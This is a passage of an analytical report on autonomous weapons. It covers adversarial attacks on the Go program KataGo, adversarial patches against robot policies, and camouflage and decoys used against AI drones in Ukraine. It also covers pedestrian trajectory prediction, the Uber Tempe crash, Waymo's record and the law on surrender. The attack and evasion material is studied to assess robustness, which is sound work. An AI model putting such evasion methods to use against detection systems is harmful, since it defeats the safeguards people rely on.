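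The second attacker led KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although its training used only about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. The attacker was otherwise so poor at Go that human amateurs could beat it. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost the ring. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of games.

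One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server without computer help. Training the attacker had required running KataGo's network many times, but he could use its method without running the network at all. An army could find a weakness in one captured drone and teach soldiers to exploit it, even if they have never seen the software.

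KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the updated program and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* "Search" in the table is the number of positions the defending program examined before each move.

| Defence | Against the original attack | Against a newly trained attack |
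|---|---|---|
| Extra training on examples of the ring attack | Stopped it | Lost 65% of games (search of 4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Stopped nearly all of it | Lost 81% of games (search of 512), but only 4% (search of 4,096) |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% of games (search of 512) | Lost 78% of games (search of 65,536) |

New attacks could beat each defence, though the second defence made them much harder. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself and never meets an opponent that plays differently. The Squad X robot had a similar gap because it had trained only on Marines who were not trying to hide.

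Testing ways to fool a machine is harder in war than in Go, because the Go attackers could play as many games as they liked, whereas a soldier who tries a bad idea in front of an armed drone may be killed. But soldiers also have more ways to try, since they can do almost anything, while a Go player can only place a stone or pass.

### Findings since 2025

Newer experiments have found the same weakness in other settings. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) used a two-player cooperative cooking game. One policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner found by the researchers' search, which excluded partners that simply sabotaged the game. The policy had learned to rely on the two cooks walking round each other clockwise, and this partner didn't do that. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) used a small poker game to compare removing a player's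 options at random with removing them deliberately. Deliberate removal did 2.3 times as much damage.

Researchers have also moved from simulations to physical robots. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that an object with a specially designed surface misled a robot's learned policy, and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that printed patches disrupted robots handling objects. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026), attacks on surgical robots' visual input cut their success rate by an average of 61% over 620 physical trials on artificial tissue. The paper still describes the study as theoretical, partly because it includes little testing of attacks made without inside knowledge of the policy. None of these robots was a weapon, and an enemy would usually know less about the target system than the researchers did.

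*Position* (2025), a paper on machine learning defences, describes a long cycle in which researchers publish a defence, others break it, and a new defence follows. An attacker needs only one route that the defenders have not covered.

### How soldiers in Ukraine adapted

Years of drone warfare in Ukraine have changed how soldiers move. By August 2026 Russian forces had mostly stopped using armoured vehicles and were advancing in small teams of lightly equipped infantry, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Forces News' *Masquerade warfare and barefoot infantry* describes teams of two or three, and adds that Russia was running short of armour anyway. RBC-Ukraine's *Thousand cuts tactic* (2026) reports that some soldiers wear thermal foil to hide their body heat. Others wait for bad weather. "Once the snowfall intensifies, we lose visibility," a Ukrainian drone officer says in The Star's *No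 winter lull in the age of drone warfare* (2026).

People still pilot most of these drones, so the soldiers are mainly hiding from human operators watching a camera feed. The change also matters for learned software, because training footage of armoured columns from 2022 contains little that resembles two men under foil in the fog.

Another measure targeted the software itself. In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian lorries painted with white zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that striped lorries no longer look like the pictures a model trained on. He expects any one pattern to have a "brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. The Russians can then change the pattern. TWZ, a defence news site,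 had already seen two designs.

The evidence that the stripes work comes from photographs and expert opinion, not measured hit rates. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) points out that the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and software, and on whether the drone also has a thermal camera. A thermal camera may still detect a hot engine even if the stripes confuse an ordinary camera.

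A decoy produces a false positive, whereas hiding makes a system miss a real target. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, November 2026) reported that Russian troops were putting mannequins in trenches. Russia also sends unarmed drones along with armed ones, and fits the unarmed ones with a lens that makes them look similar on radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) puts their price below $10,000, while a Western missile to shoot one down costs at least several hundred thousand. Ukraine answered partly with cheaper interceptors, including a drone that costs about $2,500, so that shooting at a decoy wastes less money. Reducing the price of a mistaken shot makes sense when the target is an unarmed drone over a field, but it would be a terrible solution for a weapon that mistakes civilians for soldiers.

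### People are fooled too, and engineers can retrain software

Human sentries also fall for tricks, as a defender of autonomous weapons can fairly point out. In January 2025, Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post, made a fake radio call near Pokrovsk, pretending to be inside a trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, two Russian soldiers came out of a bunker to check, so the Ukrainians learned which side held the trench. Maurin, who has founded a company that makes decoys, thinks deception can also work on automated targeting, but he calls this a proposal, not something he has observed.

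Human drone operators face deception too. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons left in plain view near well-hidden real ones. A machine should therefore be compared with a sentry facing the same tricks, but the Squad X accounts contain no such comparison.

People do have an advantage once somebody explains the trick. Tseng and colleagues note that a novice Go player can easily learn to defend against the ring attack and that variations on it make little difference to a human. KataGo trained on many examples of the attack and still lost to new versions. A sergeant who hears about the cardboard box will probably be suspicious of a moving barrel, but a model retrained on boxes may not flag it. Sentries also differ from one another, unlike copies of the same software.

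The second reply is that developers can retrain quickly. Tseng and colleagues support this up to a point, since they found that defending against any one fixed attack took much less computing power than finding it. Over their nine rounds of attack and repair, the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the repairs. According to the Radionavigation Laboratory, Ukrainian forces had confirmed by June 2026, within weeks of the first pictures of striped lorries, that they were continuously adapting too. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russian companies that continuously retrain their models on data from real operations.

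How often fighters can fool the machine depends on how quickly each side adapts. If the enemy changes methods every 60 days and an update takes 15 days to reach the drones, each new method works for a quarter of the time it is in use. If the enemy changes methods every 20 days, each one works for three quarters of that time. The delay includes noticing that the old model has stopped working, collecting pictures, retraining the model and loading the new version.

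Testing retrained models adds further delay. According to Gleave and colleagues, makers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that later training can't introduce new faults. Their own retraining introduced such a fault when the runner they had repaired got worse against its ordinary opponent. Retraining can also produce more false positives. Suppose ten soldiers are hiding behind branches in an area with 10,000 ordinary bushes. A retrained model that finds all ten but also marks 1% of the bushes as people will raise 110 alarms, 100 of them false. If an army rushes out such an update, its weapon will be better at finding hidden soldiers but also more likely to fire at things that aren't soldiers.

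## How well can machines predict civilians and crowds?

Most civilians are not trying to fool a machine, so they ought to be easier to predict than soldiers hiding under thermal foil, but they can still move into danger during an attack. Suppose a drone is five seconds away from a parked truck when a woman steps out of a doorway six metres from it. At an ordinary walking pace, she could be beside the truck when the drone arrives. To keep her safe, the software or its user has to recognise her as a person and also work out where she is going.

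### Forecasting the next few seconds

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where a person or vehicle will be in the next few seconds. The software starts from a track, a list of positions measured at regular intervals. It may also use the tracks of people nearby and a map of walls and kerbs. It produces a list of future positions, and the time these cover is the forecast horizon. One standard test uses ETH/UCY, a set of recordings of pedestrians in five places. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the software gets eight positions covering 3.2 seconds of walking and forecasts the next twelve, which cover 4.8 seconds.

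Researchers then measure how far the forecast was from the truth. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between forecast and true positions over the whole horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last position only. For N people and T forecast positions:

ADE = (1 / NT) · Σᵢ Σₜ ‖p̂ᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t)‖

FDE = (1 / N) · Σᵢ ‖p̂ᵢ(T) − pᵢ(T)‖

Here pᵢ(t) is person i's actual position at step t, and p̂ᵢ(t) is their predicted position. If a forecast's error starts at zero and grows by 0.1 metres at each of twelve steps, its ADE is 0.65 metres and its FDE is 1.2 metres. For a drone that arrives at the last forecast step, FDE is the relevant measure.

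A woman in a doorway might walk to a truck or go back inside. A single forecast chosen to keep the average error low may place her halfway between the two, which would be wrong in either case. Many models therefore predict a range of possible paths. To test them, researchers commonly sample 20 paths and score only the one closest to what happened.

That "best-of-20" score can make a model look much more accurate than it is. If 19 paths miss by 3 metres and one misses by 0.2 metres, the score is 0.2 metres, although the average miss is almost 2.9. A weapon has to act before anybody knows which path was right. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* acknowledges that this scoring favours models that make several guesses, and suggests also checking whether the predicted probabilities are accurate.

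### Walking as a response to forces

Engineers can also write rules for how people walk, and the best-known set dates from 1995. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treated a pedestrian as if forces were pushing and pulling on them. For a pedestrian α, the model is:

dw_α/dt = (v⁰_α e_α − v_α) / τ_α + Σ_β F_αβ + Σ_B F_αB + Σ_i F_αi + fluctuations

The left-hand side is the rate of change of w, the velocity the pedestrian would prefer. The first term on the right pulls the actual velocity, v, towards a desired speed, v⁰, in the direction of the destination, e, at a rate set by the time τ. The F terms are pushes away from every other person (β) and every wall or kerb (B), and pulls towards attractions such as friends or shop windows (i). Random fluctuations account for other variation, such as whether someone passes an obstacle on the left or the right.

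Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 metres per second and a τ of half a second, so someone standing still starts accelerating at about 2.7 metres per second squared. With their numbers, a wall half a metre away pushes the person away at about 4 metres per second squared, and a wall one metre away at only about 0.3. These forces represent the person's own motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, not physical contact.

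These few rules reproduced patterns that people form in real streets. In the simulations, pedestrians walking in opposite directions formed lanes, about four on a walkway ten metres wide, although the equation contains nothing about lanes. At a narrow door, one group streamed through until the pressure of people waiting on the other side reversed the flow.

Helbing and Molnár limited the model to familiar situations, in which people react more or less automatically. They classed choosing a destination as a more complex decision, which a model can describe only in probabilities. That is a serious gap for military use, because the equation needs the destination as an input. If the woman sees the drone, she may forget about the truck and run for a cellar. The model can describe how she runs only after someone enters the cellar as her new destination.

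### What learned predictors add

A learned predictor replaces the hand-written forces with a neural network trained on recorded tracks of real people. It can pick up habits that nobody thought to write down, but they are the habits of people in the places where the tracks were recorded.

Recent predictors do well on the standard recordings. On the ETH scene, *ART* (2026) lists strong methods with errors of about 0.35 metres on average and 0.42 to 0.47 metres at the end of the forecast, counting only the best of 20 forecasts. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026), which covers robots with colour and depth cameras, reports errors of 0.55 and 0.85 metres on the same scene, the lowest of the nine methods it compares. Papers do not all score forecasts the same way, so these figures cannot be used to rank methods across the two papers.

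Errors also depend heavily on the place. *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both ordinary and best-guess scores. One version of its method had an ordinary final error of 1.84 metres on the ETH scene but 0.79 metres on the Zara2 scene. For scale, someone walking at 1.34 metres a second covers about 6.4 metres in 4.8 seconds.

Predictors make larger errors when the new setting differs more from the one they trained on. *ACME* (2026) introduces recordings of people from several cultures around several kinds of robot, and tests six well-known predictors trained on ETH/UCY. Their best-of-20 errors rose by an average of 0.1 metres over the whole path and 0.15 metres at the end. Many people in the new recordings were standing still, which is easy to forecast. For those who were moving, the errors were 0.38 and 0.72 metres higher than on ETH/UCY.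 Part of that larger gap may come from leaving out the easy cases, but even the smaller gap suggests that a predictor trained in one country may be less accurate in another.

The other common recordings also show peaceful scenes. *AGMA* (2026) uses footage of a university campus filmed from above and footage from a social robot. *ART* also includes basketball players, who try to mislead each other, but on a marked court and with a known aim. Training software on all of these recordings would still give it very few examples of how a family runs from an explosion.

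### Frightened and tightly packed crowds

In 2000, Helbing, Illés Farkas and Tamás Vicsek extended the social force model to emergencies in *Simulating dynamical features of escape panic* by adding the physical forces between bodies that touch. In their simulations, a crowd that tried to leave a room faster could get out more slowly, because people jammed at the door. A predictor that only raised everyone's walking speed would wrongly show the crowd outside while people were still stuck at the door.

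People in very dense crowds can lose control over where they go. Helbing, Anders Johansson and Habib Al-Abideen studied video of the 2006 crush near Mecca in *Dynamics of crowd disasters* (2007). As the density rose, smooth walking gave way to stop-and-go waves, and then to a kind of turbulence that pushed people in all directions. By then, knowing someone's destination would hardly have helped to predict their next few steps.

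Frightened people do not always act selfishly or at random, however. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 London bombings for *The nature of collective resilience*, published in 2009. Survivors described a great deal of mutual help and little selfish behaviour. Such help can make people's movements harder to predict, because a model that sends everyone away from danger will be wrong about someone who runs back to carry a neighbour.

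Some things about a crowd are easier to forecast than what any one person in it will do. Helbing and Molnár say that earlier work had considerable success comparing pedestrian flows with the equations for moving fluids. A forecast that 200 people will pass through a gate in the next minute is useful to a station planner. It is much less useful to someone deciding whether to fire, because the law protects each civilian individually.

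Small individual risks also add up. Suppose 30 people are in a market, and each has a 2% chance of walking into the danger area before a munition lands. If they move independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

People in a crowd probably won't move independently. One shout may send ten of them to the same doorway. If the doorway is inside the danger area, a calculation that treats their movements as independent will badly underestimate the chance of many casualties at once.

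### Why a robot can freeze in a crowd

A ground robot has to find a way through the people around it, which causes a further difficulty that roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause addressed it in 2010 in *Unfreezing the robot*.

A robot might have to cross a street ten metres wide with three people spread out ahead of it. To be safe, its software avoids anywhere each person might be. If the area it avoids grows by half a metre a second on each side of a person, each person blocks a strip one metre wide after one second, leaving plenty of room between them. After four seconds each strip is four metres wide, and the three strips cover the whole street. Every path then looks unsafe, so the robot stops. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion".

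Better forecasts of each person would narrow the strips, but the same paper explains that even perfect forecasts would not solve the problem. In a dense crowd there may be no gap until somebody makes one, as people usually do by turning a shoulder or slowing down for whoever is coming the other way. Software that forecasts everyone's path as if the robot were not there doesn't account for people making room for it.

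The remedy is to forecast the people and the robot together. Trautman and Krause's method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a range of likely paths for everyone, including the robot. It then gives a low probability to any combination in which two of them come too close. The combinations that remain likely include ones in which a person steps slightly left and the robot passes on the right. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) points out that this method assumes everybody cooperates to make room.

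Another approach is to keep the robot away from places where it might get stuck. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) forecasts where pedestrians are heading, marks the zone where the robot might freeze, and steers it round that zone. In simulations and indoor tests with real robots, this cut freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenes.

Designers can reasonably assume that people in a shopping centre will cooperate with a robot, but around an armed robot one person may freeze in fear and another may block its way on purpose. Fighters could learn to stop the robot by having three people walk slowly in front of it. An engineer could prevent this by shrinking the safety margins, but the robot would then be more likely to run into people who had only failed to move. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* also describes robots that ask permission to pass between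 two people who are talking. Soldiers might well want an armed robot to have a loudspeaker for this, but frightened people may run before it finishes asking.

Dense crowds can also make a robot lose track of its own position. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* notes that people may hide all the landmarks it navigates by. The robot then has to predict everyone's movement from an uncertain estimate of its own position.

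### How changing labels reset a forecast in Tempe

Driverless cars provide the best measurements of how well such forecasts work among ordinary people, and a well-documented case of one failing. One night in 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but did not correctly forecast her path.

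| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
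| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The forecasts kept changing because the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever it gave the object a new label. Working out a direction of travel takes at least two positions, so after each new label the software treated her as something that had just appeared. It then either assumed she was not moving or gave her the usual goal for that label, such as following the lane.

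The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB found that its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. If the software had labelled her a pedestrian for long enough, it might still have predicted from her speed that she would cross. Pedestrians were not especially rare there. After the crash, the city counted 66 in one day on a nearby stretch of the road, although an event had probably raised the number.

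The car had enough room to stop. At that speed, it needed about 42 metres within the braking limits Uber had set, and it was still about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for another second. Uber had added that delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

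More training pictures might have kept the label steadier, but people wrote the rule that discarded her track and decided which pedestrians the design would allow for. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes. Any weapon that tracks people needs the same precaution, because its software may relabel someone several times as they bend down, pick up a child or get on a bicycle, even if they keep moving in a straight line.

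### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's figures are far better. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

These are the company's own numbers, but an outside study supports them. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

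In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the miles counted were driven by versions no longer on the road. The comparison with human drivers also covers city streets but not freeways, where some of the cars' most obvious recent mistakes took place.

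Still, a reduction this large is strong evidence that a machine can operate safely around ordinary pedestrians. It is weaker evidence that the machine can predict what they will do, because a car that slows down whenever its forecasts are uncertain can avoid hitting people even if many of those forecasts are wrong.

Waymo's cars have done much worse when people suspend the usual rules of the road, as they did in the freeway work zones and when the Highway Patrol vehicle was slowing traffic. According to Potter, three more cars drove into a closure on November 5, after the company had made corrections and returned to the freeways. The next day, an officer had to swerve in front of the car that was trying to pass the Highway Patrol vehicle.

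Police operations have also caused trouble for driverless cars. In late 2025 a Waymo carried a passenger into an armed police standoff in Los Angeles, where a suspect was lying on the ground surrendering. *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025) describes the street as blocked by police vehicles, but ABC Audio (2025) reports that police said they had not yet blocked traffic. *Self-Driving Waymo Taxi Enters LAPD Standoff Scene* (2025) adds that the car turned away after about 15 seconds and did not affect the arrest.

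None of these mistakes hurt anyone, and they barely affect the crash statistics, because such scenes are rare in American traffic and a wrong turn doesn't count as a crash. In a town under attack, the machine may encounter closed roads, armed men and people on the ground all day.

### Which of these conditions exist in war

Predictions of ordinary movement should carry over fairly well from a city like Phoenix to a war zone, because in either place a walking person can't get far from a straight line in the next second or so. Families in a war zone still queue for bread and cross roads in predictable places. A system that forecasts one second ahead, with a generous margin, could be quite accurate on a quiet day. At five seconds, accuracy depends much more on where the person is going and on anything that might change their destination.

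Driverless cars also depend on good maps. Uber's software would run only on routes the company had already driven and recorded in detail, including every kerb and traffic signal. Shelling can block a street overnight or open a new way through a wall, and people will start using the new route before anyone updates the map.

Traffic rules help even more. A self-driving car can predict that other drivers will keep to their lane and stop at a red light because they have agreed to follow those rules and want to avoid a collision as much as its passengers do. Fighters have made no such agreement about how to behave around an autonomous weapon. Civilians may want to avoid it, but nobody has told them what it will do next.

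Waymo can also learn from half a million rides a week, on the same streets and among much the same people. An army has few recordings of civilians during an attack and cannot ethically stage real attacks to get more. It may also have to fight in a place where it has never filmed.

The authorities also help driverless cars. Sierra Daily News describes California rules that let emergency officials close an area to them and require cars already inside to leave. A weapon could receive similar instructions about a hospital or an evacuation route, but only if its radio link wasn't jammed and both sides shared the instructions honestly and quickly.

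A driverless car that cannot interpret a scene can usually slow down and wait for help, though even this sometimes goes wrong. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (March 2026) reported that a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer got in and drove the car away. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people damaged at least six Waymo cars and set some of them on fire, according to Fortune (2025). If an armed robot stopped in an angry crowd, someone could take its weapon.

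For a weapon, the closest equivalent to stopping is holding fire. That is normally the safest choice for civilians, and an army can make it the default whenever forecasts become uncertain. But holding fire is riskier for soldiers when the weapon is protecting them from an attack, and commanders will then be tempted to let it fire on less certain forecasts. Some weapons, such as artillery shells, also can't be called off once fired, whereas a drone can still turn away from the truck when the woman comes out of her doorway.

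## Can a machine tell a fighter from a civilian or a person surrendering?

Even if a system could predict exactly where the woman in the doorway will walk, that would not be enough to determine whether a weapon may attack her. Suppose she is carrying a heavy bag towards some soldiers with a mortar. From above, the scene could look the same whether the bag holds her shopping or ammunition for the mortar. If it holds shopping, she is a civilian who happens to be going that way, but if it holds ammunition, she may have lost her protection from attack for as long as she is carrying it.

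### Legal status depends on conduct

Many of the rules on whom an army may attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Civilians lose their protection only while they "take a direct part in hostilities". An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026, Texas National Security Review) gives examples of direct participation in hostilities that are hard to detect, including acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone and laying roadside bombs. A man talking on the phone at a window may be a lookout or may be calling a relative. A sharper camera would not help much, because the difference lies in what he is saying and to whom.

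Governments also disagree about how long a civilian who fights can lawfully be attacked. *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) describes the dispute over people who fight repeatedly. According to the ICRC, a farmer who plants bombs at night regains his protection each time he stops. The United States rejects this "revolving door" and considers him a lawful target between attacks. Engineers cannot label an image of him during that time as civilian or target until somebody has chosen one of these readings.

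Fighters gain protection from attack when they are hors de combat, or out of the fight. Under Article 41 of the protocol, this applies to a person who is in the enemy's power, who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, provided he refrains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. The article covers anyone whom an attacker should have recognised as hors de combat, so an attacker who failed to notice may still have broken the law.

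A wound alone does not change a soldier's status. A man with a shattered leg who keeps firing is still a lawful target, but he stops being one when he faints. A parachute alone does not determine a person's status either. Article 42 forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress, and once they land in enemy territory they must get a chance to surrender. Paratroopers on their way to a battle have no such protection. A perception model could label "person under parachute" correctly every time without establishing whether the weapon may fire.

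### What counts as surrender

Treaties don't define surrender in much detail, so Buchan examined military manuals and other evidence of what states do. He proposes a test with three questions:

1. Has the person done something that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight?
2. Could the opposing force reasonably be expected to notice this in the circumstances?
3. Has the person submitted unconditionally to the opposing force's authority?

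Under many military manuals, a soldier who puts down his weapon and raises his hands has surrendered. A white flag signals surrender in the manuals of Cameroon, Belgium and France and a request to negotiate in the American manual, while the British manual supports both readings. Running away does not count as surrender. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces kept attacking Iraqi troops who were retreating, and the Pentagon defended the attacks by arguing that a retreating force remains dangerous. Soldiers who run are therefore lawful targets, and a drone may have to distinguish them from protected civilians running along the same road.

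Buchan's second question takes account of the confusion of battle, but he argues that attackers should still use equipment they have to hand, such as binoculars or night-vision goggles, when there is time. By that reasoning, an army whose drone has an excellent camera has to notice more than one whose drone has a poor camera. Wood argues that a weapon's limits restrict where its user may send it and do not excuse the user, which addresses the concern that Buchan's reasoning rewards armies for buying poor cameras.

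The third question is whether the person surrendering obeys orders. Captors can order people to kneel, lie down or keep still, and anyone who refuses a reasonable order may lose their protection. During the 1982 Falklands War, a British army legal chief advised that troops still under fire from other Argentine soldiers could stay in position and order those surrendering to come forward, provided this did not put the surrendering soldiers in the crossfire. A weapon with no loudspeaker cannot give such an order, so it cannot test whether anyone would obey.

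According to American military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, two insurgents in the Iraq war got out of a truck and tried to surrender to an Apache helicopter, which had a crew but could not take prisoners. A military lawyer advised the crew that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men. Buchan agrees with the scholar Adam Roberts that this advice was "dogmatic and wrong", and points out that the rule on surrender forbids attacking people who have surrendered but doesn't require anyone to detain them. If he is right, an army can't excuse a drone's attack on a surrendering soldier by saying that the drone couldn't detain him.

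Attackers don't normally have to offer a chance to surrender before they fire. Human rights law may require a government to offer one in a civil war when it has the situation under control, but Buchan finds that courts have contradicted one another on this. A government that wanted to use an autonomous weapon in that situation would be wise to equip the weapon to issue a warning.

### Why most alarms can be false

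Suppose a model correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. A drone uses it to classify 1,000 people in a town, 20 of whom are fighters. The model correctly marks 19 of them as fighters, but it also marks 5% of the 980 civilians, or 49 people, as fighters. Most of the 68 people it marks are therefore civilians.

Let p be the share of fighters among the people in view, a_f the model's accuracy on fighters and a_c its accuracy on civilians. The share of marked people who really are fighters is:

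p · a_f / (p · a_f + (1 − p) · (1 − a_c))

If the civilians start to flee and the model's accuracy on them falls to 90%, it marks 98 of them as fighters. The last row of the table shows the same model's results over a line of trenches where nearly everyone is a fighter.

| Scene | Accuracy on civilians | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Civilians as a share of those marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
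| Town, 20 fighters and 980 civilians | 95% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| Same town, civilians fleeing | 90% | 19 | 98 | 84% |
| Trenches, 980 fighters and 20 civilians | 95% | 931 | 1 | 0.1% |

For 19 out of every 20 marks in the town to be right, the model could wrongly mark only one civilian, which would require 99.9% accuracy on civilians. These accuracy figures are invented for illustration. Bondar said that software on Ukrainian drones could not yet tell a soldier from a civilian, which suggests that even 95% may be too high.

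A model's confidence score can mislead because it depends partly on the mix of people in the training pictures. Suppose half of those pictures showed fighters, and a score of 95% was right 95% of the time in tests with the same mix. In a town where only 2% of people are fighters, the same score means a 28% chance that the person is one. Engineers can correct the score if they know the proportion of fighters, but nobody has a reliable count in a town under attack, and the proportion changes as families leave.

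The law requires that a person be treated as a civilian when there is doubt. If someone the software marks as a fighter is still more likely to be a civilian, the mark alone is surely not enough to justify an attack, whatever level of confidence the software reports. There is less doubt in the trenches, where a marked person is probably a fighter, but a fighter who surrenders there may not be attacked.

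### Sparrow's argument about surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that machines may learn to recognise military targets very accurately in some settings, but argues that they could still fail to recognise surrender. To recognise it, they have to see what a person is doing as well as what the person is, and interpret that behaviour. Signs of surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit, so the machine has to work out what someone intends. According to Sparrow, a person who surrenders intends to stop fighting, to signal this, and to make the signal so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent.

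In 2015 he thought that reliable recognition from a moving machine in natural light was beyond the best computer vision, but cheap drones now come close to it with vehicles. His point about interpretation has held up better, because two people can raise their arms in the same way and mean different things.

Sparrow sets out three possible standards for a machine but doesn't choose between them. The machine might have to do as well as soldiers actually do, as well as a soldier who makes every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Someone who cares only about reducing wrongful deaths should accept the first, because replacing soldiers with a machine that made fewer mistakes would save lives. Someone who thinks each surrendering soldier has a right to proper care would want at least the second. Applying even the first standard requires figures on how often human soldiers fail.

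One remedy is to require a person's approval before the weapon attacks. Sparrow argues that every attack would need approval, because if the weapon requested it only when it detected a possible surrender, no one would review the cases where it had failed to detect a surrender. But a weapon that always needs approval cannot attack when its radio link is jammed.

Sparrow makes an exception for weapons on what he calls a "tight leash". These travel fast or over a short distance, and a person can see the few possible targets at launch. That person can check whether anyone is surrendering, so the weapon doesn't need to. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a torpedo, which may run for as long as 40 minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders in that time, he considers its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime.

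A weapon on a "long leash" searches for its own targets over a wide area or a long time. An example is an underwater drone ordered to attack all military shipping in a region. Nobody checks whether a ship has surrendered before the drone attacks it. Using the drone may also come close to breaking the ban on ordering that there be no survivors, because a crew that wants to surrender may have no way to do so. Sparrow says he remains "conflicted" about these weapons. The chance of hitting a surrendered ship might be low enough to accept, but it still seems wrong to him to launch a weapon that could strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

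The exception for short flights works better for torpedoes than for small drones used against infantry. A ship's crew may not notice a torpedo until very late, and surrendering a ship takes time. Soldiers can often hear a drone coming, and seeing it may make them surrender. Suppose that in a quiet period one soldier in 1,000 surrenders each minute. The chance that the target surrenders during a 20-second flight is then about one in 3,000. If one soldier in 50 surrenders when he sees the drone, the chance is about 60 times as high, and shortening the flight hardly reduces it. The person who launched the drone may still have acted lawfully. But once an army knows that people surrender to approaching drones, it can no longer claim that such surrenders are unforeseeable.

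### Wood's reply

Wood argues that the law requires the people who use a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians, and that critics such as Sparrow are wrong to ask this of the weapon itself. A rifle or a bomb can't do it, and the law does not require it to. A commander must know what an autonomous weapon does badly and keep it away from places where that would cause unlawful harm. The table above supports this, because the same software was nearly always right in the trenches and usually wrong in the town.

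On surrender, Wood relies on the word "clearly" in Article 41. The person surrendering has to make the intention obvious, so soldiers do not have to guess it, and a machine can learn the recognised signs, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands. Wood states that some systems already recognise these signs, but his evidence is weak. He cites two articles from 2015 about South Korean sentry guns, and in a footnote he writes only that the systems "are claimed" to have this ability. Recognising surrender is also easier for a gun that watches an empty strip of border than for a drone over a town.

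Still, the requirement that surrender be expressed "clearly" answers much of Sparrow's objection. A machine would not have to infer intentions if people surrendered using a short list of signs and it held its fire whenever it detected one. Armies could include the white flag, whatever their manuals say about it. However, the list would not cover everyone whose surrender would be clear to any human. Someone might be trapped under a beam and shouting, or have only one arm to raise.

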